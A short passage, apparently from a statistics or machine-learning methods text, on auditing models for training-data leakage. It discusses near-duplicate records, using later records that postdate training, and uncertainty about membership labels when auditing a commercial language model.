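All of these methods treat the records as independent. Near-duplicates like those in iWildCam can hide a leak even when every propensity is right, so the hospital should exclude any 2026 patient who had an earlier stay. But unlike an ordinary test set, later records didn't exist during training, so the developer can't have trained on them, by accident or to make the audit look better.

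The auditor must also know which records are members. The hospital has a list of its training patients, but someone auditing a commercial language model may have to assume that the developer trained it on, say, old Wikipedia pages. If some of those pages were not in the training data, the audit mislabels them as members, and neither the propensity corrections nor the bootstrap accounts for this error.
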